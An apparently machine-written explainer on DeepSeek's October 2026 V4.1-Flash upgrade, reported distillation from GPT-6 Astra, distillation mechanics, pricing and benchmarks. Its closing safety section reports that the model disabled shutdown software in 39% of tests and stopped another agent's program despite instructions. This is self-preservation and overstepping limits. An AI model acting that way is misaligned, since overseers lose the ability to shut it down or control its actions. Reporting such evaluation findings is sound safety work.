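# DeepSeek's October 2026 upgrade of V4.1-Flash and its reported training on GPT-6 Astra outputs

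## DeepSeek, GPT-6 Astra and how one model learns from another

On October 17, 2026, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, an upgrade of its low-cost language model V4.1-Flash. On October 28, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had relied heavily on outputs of GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, to train their latest models. The article cited people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026).

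Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers have long distilled their own models without controversy, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. Leading AI companies say it lets rivals reproduce advanced capabilities faster.

### The companies and their models

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that publishes its main models with open weights, meaning that anyone may download the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. According to the release list in its developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2026), the company released V3 in December 2024, the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the full version of V4-Pro, then the flagship, in August. V4.1-Flash followed on September 10 and was upgraded five weeks later.

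OpenAI does not publish Astra's weights. Customers use the model through the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, or through an API, a paid interface that lets software send requests to a model and receive its output. Providers bill API use by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word.

OpenAI began releasing Astra in phases on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and API developers were due to get it within days. InfoQ (2026) lists the cloud services Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock as other ways to access it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, which covers models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI kept the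 strongest of those abilities for a small group of trusted testers, so a customer who collected Astra's answers through the ordinary API would probably not have seen them.

Astra's main selling point was its ability to work on a computer, including filling in forms, building websites, installing and testing software, and dealing with problems visible on a screen. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its graphical interface, against 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of hard command-line tasks. In its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the company also claimed the best results to date in software engineering, browsing and science. These results made Astra an obvious choice for a developer who wanted to train on another model's outputs in the autumn of 2026.

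GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) names two cheaper models released after it, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to November 17. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Of these later models, only GPT-6.1 Sol may have come out early enough to matter for the DeepSeek model released on October 17, and the October report concerned GPT-6 Astra.

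### The launch version of V4.1-Flash

The launch version is V4.1-Flash as DeepSeek first released it on September 10 (some software pages label it 0909). The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported that DeepSeek put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run them. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) described the model as the smallest member of a new family. The company considered it good enough to replace the flagship, V4-Pro, and from September 14 sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, an arrangement due to last until a V4.1-Pro appears.

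V4.1-Flash is small only in relative terms. Its backbone has 552 billion parameters, or weights, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Each token uses only a few of them because the model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small scoring component, called the router, which sends each token to a handful of them. V4.1-Flash has 384 experts to choose from. The router picks six for each token, and one further expert handles every token, according to *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source program.

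The amount of computing V4.1-Flash needs depends on its active parameters, about 16 billion for each token of output, or 3% of the backbone. The amount of memory it needs depends on its total parameters. The files take up about 511 gigabytes, including 196 billion parameters outside the backbone, in lookup tables for runs of two to four tokens. The vLLM guide lists a server with eight high-end GPUs as one machine that can hold the files. A university or a company can run V4.1-Flash on its own hardware, but hardly anyone can run it at home.

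Input tokens take even less computation, using about 8 billion active parameters each. The model has 40 layers. The first 20 form an encoder and the last 20 a decoder. When the model processes a prompt, most of the tokens pass through the encoder only. The decoder gets its information about them from the encoder's final output, through a single multiplication per layer, which nearly halves the computation needed to process the prompt. The model also accepts images, which a separate vision network converts into the same internal form as text. Its context, the material it can take into account at once, can be up to one million tokens long.

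The most unusual feature is the small attention cache, which is most clearly useful for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. A language model chooses each new token by looking back at the earlier ones. To avoid processing those again every time, the server stores a set of numbers for each one in the key-value cache. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens of commands, results and notes, the transcript ends at 500,000 tokens. But each step sends the whole transcript so far back to the model, so the inputs total about 25 million tokens, 98% of which the model has already processed. For those, the server can load the stored numbers, and the customer pays a reduced rate, the cache-hit charge. DeepSeek notes in its announcement that these charges often make up a large share of what an agent costs. A smaller cache reduces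 the memory and data transfer needed at every step, so the same hardware can keep more agents running.

DeepSeek says the part of the cache that grows with the context takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the figure for the previous V4-Flash. A full million-token context therefore takes less than one gigabyte, compared with about 390 gigabytes at the rate of DeepSeek's first model, which needed 437 times as much per token. The part that the server keeps on disk or in ordinary memory between requests shrank further, to about an eighth of its previous size. Most layers now read a long-range cache from an earlier layer instead of computing their own; by the vLLM guide's count, only four of the 40 still compute one. DeepSeek also stores each number in the main cache in about four bits. The division into encoder and decoder does not save memory by itself. *Context Compaction for World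 Models* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with that division but no sharing between layers, and finds that its cache is exactly the same size as in an ordinary design.

None of this engineering depends on another company's model, but the training data might. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, then put it through post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers, reasons and uses tools. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The last step was a form of distillation. According to the technical report, this recipe contained no new algorithm, and all the substantive changes were in the data pipeline, where DeepSeek had built large automated systems for producing synthetic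 data and practice tasks. Another developer's outputs would enter a model through this pipeline and would not change its architecture. The 1017 version has the same architecture as the launch version and differs only in its weights.

### How distillation works

To distil a language model, a developer starts by choosing prompts. The prompts determine what the student can learn, so a developer who wants a better coding agent will collect programming tasks, ideally ones the teacher can do but the student fails. The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, often several for each prompt. For an agent task, each saved answer is a whole transcript of commands and results.

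The developer then filters the teacher's answers by running code against tests, comparing mathematical answers with known solutions, and removing refusals, duplicates and muddled text. Finally, the developer trains the student to predict the remaining answers from their prompts, one token at a time. The student's weights change a little after each batch of examples, so that the teacher's next token becomes more probable.

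Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the technique in a 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. They wanted to move the abilities of a large model, or of several models together, into one small enough to use cheaply. They proposed training the student on all of the teacher's probabilities, not only its top choice. If a teacher gives a handwritten digit a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 9% chance of being a 1, the student can also learn from the 9% that this 7 looks somewhat like a 1.

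A language model makes the same kind of choice at every position in a text, with all the tokens in its vocabulary as the options. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. Let $p_T$ be the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ the student's. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_t \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

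where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. It is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. (Hinton and his co-authors also flattened both sets of probabilities by a factor they called the temperature, so that the unlikely options would count for more.)

A developer who has only the teacher's text must use a simpler loss:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

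Here the student's score depends only on the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote, and the teacher's probabilities for other tokens are lost. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it counts as distillation only because another model wrote the examples.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the text so far is "The sky today is", only three tokens can follow, and the teacher happens to write "blue". A training step raises or lowers the student's raw score for each token in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. When the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, the target for each token is the teacher's probability. When it learns from text alone, the target is 1 for "blue" and 0 for the other two tokens.

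| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push from the text "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| clear | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| grey | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.40 |

With natural logarithms, the first loss is $-(0.70\ln 0.40 + 0.25\ln 0.20 + 0.05\ln 0.40) \approx 1.09$. Its minimum is about 0.75, reached when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second loss is $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$, and it falls to zero only if the student gives "blue" a probability of 1. The text leaves out the teacher's probabilities for the other words. The teacher gives "clear" a higher probability than the student does, yet the text-only example lowers the student's probability for it.

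More text fixes this. If the developer asks again and again, the teacher will write "clear" a quarter of the time and "grey" one time in twenty, and the text-only pushes will average exactly +0.30, +0.05 and −0.35. Training on text is therefore a noisy version of training on probabilities, and a developer can make up for the missing information with more samples. (Developers who filter the samples break this equality on purpose, because a student trained only on the teacher's correct answers learns from better-than-average work.) Distillation through an API tends to involve a lot of traffic because it needs many samples.

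API customers can normally use only the text-based loss, because an API returns text. The other loss needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, commonly more than 100,000 numbers at each position. Some providers have offered the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens, which helps a little. Even then, the two models may split text into tokens differently, so the teacher's probabilities would not correspond to the student's tokens.

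### What a hidden reasoning trace withholds

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can run to many thousands of tokens, with false starts, checks and changes of plan, even when the answer is a single number. Some providers show the trace, while others hide it or show a summary. OpenAI began hiding the raw traces in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Anyone who runs V4.1-Flash on their own machine can read the full trace.

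In terms of the loss, a hidden trace removes most of the sum. Call the trace $z$ and the answer $y$. A developer who has both can train the student on

$$-\log p_S(z \mid x) - \log p_S(y \mid x, z),$$

so that it learns to produce the working and then to draw the answer from it. With the answer alone, all that remains is $-\log p_S(y \mid x)$, which trains the student to go straight from the problem to the solution. For a simple question that is fine. For a problem that took the teacher 20,000 tokens of trial and error, the student gets no example of how to search, how to notice a mistake or when to give up on an approach, and these are the skills a would-be copier most wants.

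Companies treat the traces as valuable. According to Semafor, OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for customers who try to extract reasoning, have the model's responses scored, or generate large amounts of synthetic data. In an earlier dispute, Just Security recounts, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of extracting reasoning, among other things. Such monitoring has had mixed success, in Toner's judgement, and making misuse harder also makes a product less easy to use.

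Answers are still useful for training when the reasoning trace is hidden. In reinforcement learning, the student model can work through a hard problem itself and be rewarded when it reaches the teacher's verified answer. A developer can also ask the teacher to explain its solution, which produces an account of the reasoning with the dead ends left out. Agent tasks reveal more. When a customer's own software runs the tools, it has to receive each command, so the customer can see the sequence of files opened, tests run and errors corrected, even if the thinking between commands is hidden. Since Astra's strengths are in long tasks of this kind, a developer copying it could learn a good deal without seeing a trace.

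### Theft of weights and distillation within a company

Distilling a model is different from stealing it. Stealing Astra's weights would require breaking into a computer system or getting help from an insider, and would give the thief the whole model, including its hidden reasoning, its full probabilities and the abilities OpenAI withholds from the public. A developer can distil Astra through ordinary customer accounts, though OpenAI may forbid that use. The result is a separate model with its own architecture, which resembles the teacher on the kinds of task in the training set but may be much weaker on others. At most, training on Astra's outputs would have adjusted some of V4.1-Flash's weights so that its answers were more like Astra's.

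Companies also commonly distil their own models. In a June 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions with open weights. OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom versions of its models. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access to American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary. The training step can be identical in all these cases. Distillation is easier for a company working on its own models, because it has the probabilities and the traces and has no monitoring to get around.

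DeepSeek's technical report names "on-policy distillation" as the last stage of post-training. In this method, the student model writes the text, and the teacher model supplies its probabilities for each token the student chose. The student thus gets corrections on its own mistakes, which it would not get from training on the teacher's finished answers. The teacher must score text it did not write, so a developer would ordinarily use a model whose weights it holds, such as an earlier or more specialised model of its own. This stage is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek trained on Astra's outputs. If it did, it more likely used them as worked examples for supervised fine-tuning or as reference answers for reinforcement learning.

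## What the October 17 upgrade changed

The 1017 version is a new set of weights for V4.1-Flash. vLLM's guide describes it as a minor update with the same architecture, configuration file, tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and prompt format as the launch version. DeepSeek also kept the same licence. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) reported that the weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, with code and instructions for running them.

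The upgrade is a drop-in replacement for the launch version. Anyone who runs V4.1-Flash on their own hardware only has to change the model's name in one command. API customers don't have to change anything. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name they already used, `deepseek-flash`, now points to the new weights, and the calling method and prices are unchanged. The new weights can still behave differently, so developers who tuned prompts to the launch version may have to retest them. The launch weights remain available for download, and vLLM recommends them for reproducing earlier results. Outsiders can therefore run both versions on the same prompts and software, and attribute any consistent difference to the weights.

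The 1017 version was still the current Flash model on November 13, the date of the latest change log entry, which added web search, file reading and similar features to `deepseek-flash` without new weights. A larger model, V4.1-Pro, may be close. On November 8, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) that DeepSeek had begun limited testing of it. The report's main evidence was a private test by a developer of the agent software LobeHub, in which DeepSeek's V4-Pro service passed 32 of 50 tasks, up from 24 for the August version. V4.1-Pro would succeed V4-Pro, which is still in service because user demand led DeepSeek to drop its plan to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash.

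### How many parameters the model has

Published figures for the model's size differ because they count different parts. DeepSeek's September announcement, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, gives 552 billion parameters, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives the same total in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. The downloadable model contains about 763 billion parameters.

The 552 billion figure covers only the backbone. The two lookup tables outside it each have about 384 million rows of 256 numbers, so together they hold about 197 billion parameters. A drafting module adds roughly 14 billion, which brings the total to about 763 billion. The module predicts the next five tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one.

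vLLM's inventory of the files leads to the same total by another route. It lists 557.2 billion parameters in the experts (including the drafting module's), 196.6 billion in the tables, 7.4 billion in attention and related parts, and 2.0 billion in the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. The files also contain 23.6 billion scale factors, which restore compressed weights to their proper range and which developers do not normally count as parameters.

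For someone planning to run the model, 763 billion is the more useful number, since the tables take up 183 of the 476 gibibytes on disk. vLLM can keep the tables in the server's ordinary memory instead of GPU memory without affecting the output. All of these figures also apply to the launch version.

### Higher scores, faster completion and shorter outputs

DeepSeek (2026) claims in its release note that, compared with the launch version, the 1017 version scores higher on benchmarks, completes tasks faster and writes shorter outputs. The company calls this "a Pareto improvement in performance and cost". A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one thing better and nothing worse.

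The claim is notable because performance and cost usually rise together. A model that reasons for longer tends to score higher, and the customer pays for every token of the reasoning. V4.1-Flash has a reasoning-effort setting from 1 to 100 that lets the customer choose how much reasoning to buy. The software adds the chosen number to the start of the prompt as a short line of text, and the model has learned to adjust the length of its reasoning to that number. The setting does not switch any part of the network on or off.

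The same effort level name can mean different settings on DeepSeek's API and in the open-source software. On the API, "low", "high" and "max" stand for 50, 75 and 100. In the open-source software, "low" is 25, "high" is 50, "xhigh" is 75 and "max" is 100. A developer who tests "high" on the API and then on a private server therefore unintentionally lowers the effort from 75 to 50. DeepSeek uses 100 for its published scores and reports that settings of 60 to 80 recover most of that accuracy with well under half the tokens.

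Plotting a model's score against its cost per task at several effort levels normally gives a rising curve. Raising the effort moves the model along that curve, while a Pareto improvement shifts the curve so that customers get a higher score for the same money or the same score for less. DeepSeek's release note includes such a plot for DeepSWE v1.1, a software-engineering benchmark, showing the share of tasks solved at the first attempt against the cost per task.

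Even if the claim holds on a benchmark's average, the new version may take longer on some tasks or fail some that the old one solved. DeepSeek's October list of scores in the change log also leaves out the three cybersecurity tests that appeared in the September list, so readers cannot use it to rule out a decline on those tests.

The 1017 version's outputs are shorter than the launch version's but still long for a model of its kind. At maximum effort, it wrote 210 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, compared with a median of 140 million for comparable models, and the firm calls it very verbose. DeepSeek's written notes do not include the percentage reduction in output length.

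Shorter outputs probably explain much of the gain in speed. With an unchanged architecture, each token takes as much computation as before, so on the same hardware a task finishes sooner mainly because the model writes fewer tokens or takes fewer steps. A better-trained drafting module could also help if the main model accepted more of its draft tokens. Artificial Analysis measured about 230 tokens per second, and at that rate, writing 50,000 fewer tokens over a long task saves about three and a half minutes.

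### Prices and a worked bill

DeepSeek charges separately for output, fresh input and cached input, the part of a prompt that its servers have already processed. Franzen (2026) reported the launch prices in a VentureBeat article on the model's September debut. The October upgrade did not change them, and the change log lists no later adjustment up to November 13. DeepSeek last changed its prices in September, when it cut them as V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives the older rates.

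| US dollars per million tokens | V4-Flash, off-peak | V4.1-Flash, off-peak | V4.1-Flash, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Fresh input | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Output | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

In early September, peak hours ran from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which are office hours in China. A customer in the United States could work a normal day entirely at the off-peak rate.

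The long agent task from the previous section shows how shorter outputs lower a bill when prices stay the same. The agent starts with a prompt of 5,000 tokens and takes 100 steps. At each step the model writes 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and the tools return 3,000. DeepSeek bills each token of the transcript as fresh input once and as cached input after that. Suppose a new version does the same work in the same number of steps but writes 1,500 tokens per step, a figure invented for this example. At off-peak prices, the two bills are as follows.

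| | Tokens before (millions) | Cost before (US dollars) | Tokens after (millions) | Cost after (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 24.75 | 0.074 | 22.32 | 0.067 |
| Fresh input | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.45 | 0.068 |
| Output | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| Total | | 0.269 | | 0.225 |

The bill falls by about 17%. Two thirds of the saving comes from the shorter output itself, and the rest comes from the input. Each step resends everything the model wrote in earlier steps, so writing less also shortens the input. If the model instead kept its old output length but finished in 90 steps, the bill would fall by about an eighth.

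Output makes up less than 1% of the tokens in this example but over 40% of the cost, only because cached input is so cheap. At the fresh-input price, the agent's 25 million input tokens would cost about $3.79 instead of $0.15. The September price cut saved this customer more than the shorter outputs would. The same tokens would have cost about $0.42 at V4-Flash prices, compared with $0.27 at V4.1-Flash prices.

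On October 17, DeepSeek also opened its search engine to API customers for an extra 75 cents per 1,000 calls. An agent that made 40 searches would add three cents to the bill.

### The tools DeepSeek tuned it for

A model works as an agent through a harness, a program that gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. DeepSeek says it optimised the 1017 version for its own DeepSeek Harness, Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, and other platforms it does not name. It advises DeepSeek Harness users to upgrade to version 0.2.1-rc.1 or later.

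This continues the approach DeepSeek took with the launch version. The Chinese business outlet Yicai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had specially trained that model for different configurations of DeepSeek Harness. Tencent also has a financial interest in the result, because it put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round and became the largest outside investor.

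A model trained inside a particular harness gets used to that program's tools and the format of their results, so customers who use other software may see a smaller improvement. However, the benefit does not seem to be limited to the harnesses used in training. DeepSeek ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reported a rise from 31.2 to 42.3, although it did not state in the change log which harness it used for the September score.

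### What DeepSeek disclosed about the training

The upgrade changed the model's weights but kept its architecture, which implies more training. DeepSeek most likely kept the results of pretraining and did further post-training. It did the same in July with V4-Flash, the previous generation, which the change log describes as having the same architecture and size as the preview version and as "only re-post-trained". By DeepSeek's figures, that put V4-Flash far ahead of the preview of the larger V4-Pro on agent benchmarks. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* also describes a broad improvement on agent tasks. A large gain from a weights-only update is therefore not unusual for DeepSeek.

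DeepSeek has not said which version of the model the October training started from. It could have continued from the finished launch version, or gone back to the model from before post-training and repeated that stage with different data. The published files would have the same size and layout in either case.

DeepSeek disclosed nothing about the training data in its release note or change log, including whether the data contained outputs from other companies' models. The only method it named is "reinforcement learning with self-feedback", which it says improved the model's ability to build complete projects. The release note illustrates this ability with a 3D model of the Forbidden City, a browser-based racing game, a recreation of the video game Portal 2 and an animated landscape that runs from prehistory to the present.

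DeepSeek does not define self-feedback. It probably means that the model checks its own work, for example by running a game it has written and looking at the screen, and that its assessment helps set the reward. This kind of training does not need a teacher model. But DeepSeek mentions self-feedback only for building whole projects, and could still have used another model's outputs elsewhere in the update.

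## How capable the upgraded model is

The 1017 version outscores the launch version on all ten tests where DeepSeek has published results for both. It roughly matches GPT-6 Astra on one software-engineering test and trails it by a wide margin on a test of command-line work. Among models with open weights, it placed first in one outside ranking from October and second in another.

### DeepSeek's scores before and after

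DeepSeek listed these scores in its change log in September and October. All are out of 100.

| Test | What it asks the model to do | Launch version | 1017 version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete hard tasks on a command line | 31.2 | 42.3 | 11.1 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a working program from scratch | 20.3 | 29.1 | 8.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer expert-level questions in over 100 subjects | 36.8 | 42.6 | 5.8 |
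| AutomationBench | Carry out workflows in business software | 54.8 | 60.5 | 5.7 |
| Chartography, with tools | Read charts | 78.9 | 83.0 | 4.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do multi-step professional work | 31.8 | 35.4 | 3.6 |
| BabyVision, with tools | Solve visual puzzles that small children can solve | 89.6 | 92.5 | 2.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Add features to real open-source software | 74.2 | 77.0 | 2.8 |
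| NL2Repo-Bench | Write a whole code repository from a description | 65.4 | 68.2 | 2.8 |
| ZeroBench, with tools | Solve very hard visual puzzles, with five tries at each | 49.0 | 51.0 | 2.0 |

The October list also includes a score of 72.1 on Apex Bench v1.1, which has no September score, and leaves out nine of the 19 September tests. The launch version's results on four of those nine were 90.9 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 65.6 on MathArena Apex (competition mathematics), 63.9 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and a rating of 3471 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The other five are two older versions of Terminal-Bench and three cybersecurity tests.

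DeepSeek tested the model with settings that favour high scores. The model card for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF* reproduces, lists the maximum reasoning effort of 100 and a context of one million tokens for most coding tests and 512,000 for visual tests. According to vLLM, DeepSeek also allowed at least 256,000 tokens of output. A customer who lowers the effort or caps the output at a few thousand tokens will probably see weaker results.

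The two Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores are not strictly comparable because DeepSeek ran the launch version in its own harness and the 1017 version in Claude Code. The switch probably did not inflate the gain, since the launch version scored slightly lower on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Claude Code (88.0) than in DeepSeek's harness (90.6). The smaller gains need more caution. On NL2Repo-Bench, the launch version's score is 64.0 in the model card and 65.4 in the change log, an unexplained difference half the size of the October improvement.

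### Comparison with Astra and other models

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reports 57.9 for GPT-6 Astra, which is 15.6 points above the 1017 version. The 1017 version scores higher on DeepSWE, where DeepSeek reports 77.0 for it. Datacurve, which maintains the test, measured Astra at 74.1 in September, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*.

DeepSeek's September model card allows a broader comparison with three older competitors: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

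| Test | 1017 version | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.3 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.6 |
| ProgramBench | 29.1 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 42.6 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 |
| AutomationBench | 60.5 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Chartography | 83.0 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 68.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 35.4 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 27.6 |
| BabyVision | 92.5 | 94.1 | 88.9 | 85.7 |
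| DeepSWE v1.1 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 68.2 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| ZeroBench | 51.0 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 41.0 |

The 1017 version beats Kimi K3 on nine of the ten tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on eight, but Opus 5 on only three. Its clearest lead is in office-style agent work, though the AutomationBench lead is less certain because DeepSeek names version 1.0.6 of the test in October and no version in September. Its clearest weakness is Humanity's Last Exam without tools, where it must rely on knowledge from training. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* said the upgrade brought the model closer to frontier models, which fits these figures. OpenAI has released Astra and two newer Sol models since GPT-5.6 Sol, so the frontier has also moved.

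### What the lead on DeepSWE shows

DeepSWE consists of 113 feature requests from live open-source projects. Together AI, a company that hosts models, says hidden tests determine whether a model's code passes. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the leaderboard, each model works alone in a sealed container without internet access and goes through the full set of tasks four times. All models use the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, and an attempt that runs out of time counts as a failure.

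A high score on DeepSWE is therefore good evidence that a model can finish a long, well-specified programming job without help, and weak models do not get one by luck. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the DeepSWE tasks, though it had solved 39% of those on an easier coding test.

The lead over Astra is weaker evidence, because 2.9 points is only about three tasks in 113. Suppose each attempt were an independent draw with a 75% chance of success. Four attempts at each of 113 tasks make 452 draws, so the standard error of one score is

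$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{452}} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.9 points, the same size as the lead. The real error is smaller, because a model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. But the two scores also come from different testers, DeepSeek and Datacurve, and small differences in set-up could account for a few tasks.

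DeepSWE also no longer separates the best models well. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all score between 73.0 and 74.1 on it, while on Terminal-Bench 4.0 the same three range from 39.9 to 57.9. The launch version had already matched Astra on DeepSWE five weeks before the upgrade, with a score of 74.2. LLM Reference, whose list mixes results from developers and from Datacurve, placed the launch version seventh and Astra eighth, so a model can beat Astra on this test without ranking first.

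The test also covers only one kind of work. Code that passes the hidden tests may still be insecure, hard to maintain, or unacceptable to the project's maintainers. The test doesn't require a model to operate a graphical interface, the ability that was Astra's main selling point. DeepSeek has not listed a score for either version on OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test that OpenAI featured.

DeepSeek's models have a more secure advantage in cost than in accuracy. Together AI found that V4-Flash, the previous generation, cost about ten cents per DeepSWE task, compared with 61 cents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Trying V4-Flash first and sending only its failures to Luna solved 78.9% of the tasks at 38.5 cents each, which was cheaper and more accurate than using Luna alone. Customers who can check the work automatically are often better off starting with a cheap model that is nearly as good.

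### Outside measurements of the 1017 version

The 1017 version, at maximum effort, scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. It ranked second of 121 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters, whose median score is 19. The average cost was 26 cents per task.

The launch version scored 40 on the index on September 10, according to the company's post cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). The five-point rise in five weeks is large, but the firm's October page marks two of the ten tests as updated, so the two scores may not come from identical tests.

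Arena, a site that ranks models from people's use of them, offers evidence closer to everyday work. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026), a news brief labelled as AI-written, reports that the 1017 version came first among open-weight models in Agent Arena and in Arena's separate web development ranking. Its Agent Arena ranking drew on 7,498 real sessions. The model also led the open models on confirmed task success, user feedback, reliability in running commands and how well users could steer it. It made up tool calls or results in 0.48% of cases, and the median task cost about 18 cents.

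Other well-known testers add little on this version. The DeepSWE score of 77.0 is DeepSeek's own figure, and Epoch AI takes its DeepSWE results from the public leaderboard, so Epoch's listing is not a second measurement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body for AI models, does not seem to have published an evaluation of either version of V4.1-Flash. Its closest recent work, done with its British counterpart, is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers Moonshot's model.

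### Outside measurements of the launch version

The most detailed outside test of the launch version came from Vals AI (2026), a firm that evaluates models on professional and coding tasks. On the day of release, the model scored 57.86% on the Vals Index, with a margin of error of 1.16 points. It ranked 15th of 56 models and first among those with open weights. Kimi K3 scored almost the same, at 57.81%, but cost $6.47 per test, compared with 30 cents for the DeepSeek model.

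Results on individual Vals tests were uneven. The launch version ranked first of 34 models on SkillsBench and ninth of 58 on a code-migration test, where it scored 45.62%. On other tests it ranked as low as 46th of 91 and 51st of 143. It scored 4.3 points higher than V4-Flash on the index and 11.1 points higher on legal research. It was also cheaper on most agent tests, despite higher list prices, because it used far fewer tokens.

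Franzen found a similar pattern in other early outside evidence, which pointed to good performance for the price and no clear lead in intelligence.

### Safety and misuse

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran the main safety evaluation of the 1017 version. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the group ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent. These tested whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. Fangcun said it received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

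The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including some involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2%. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

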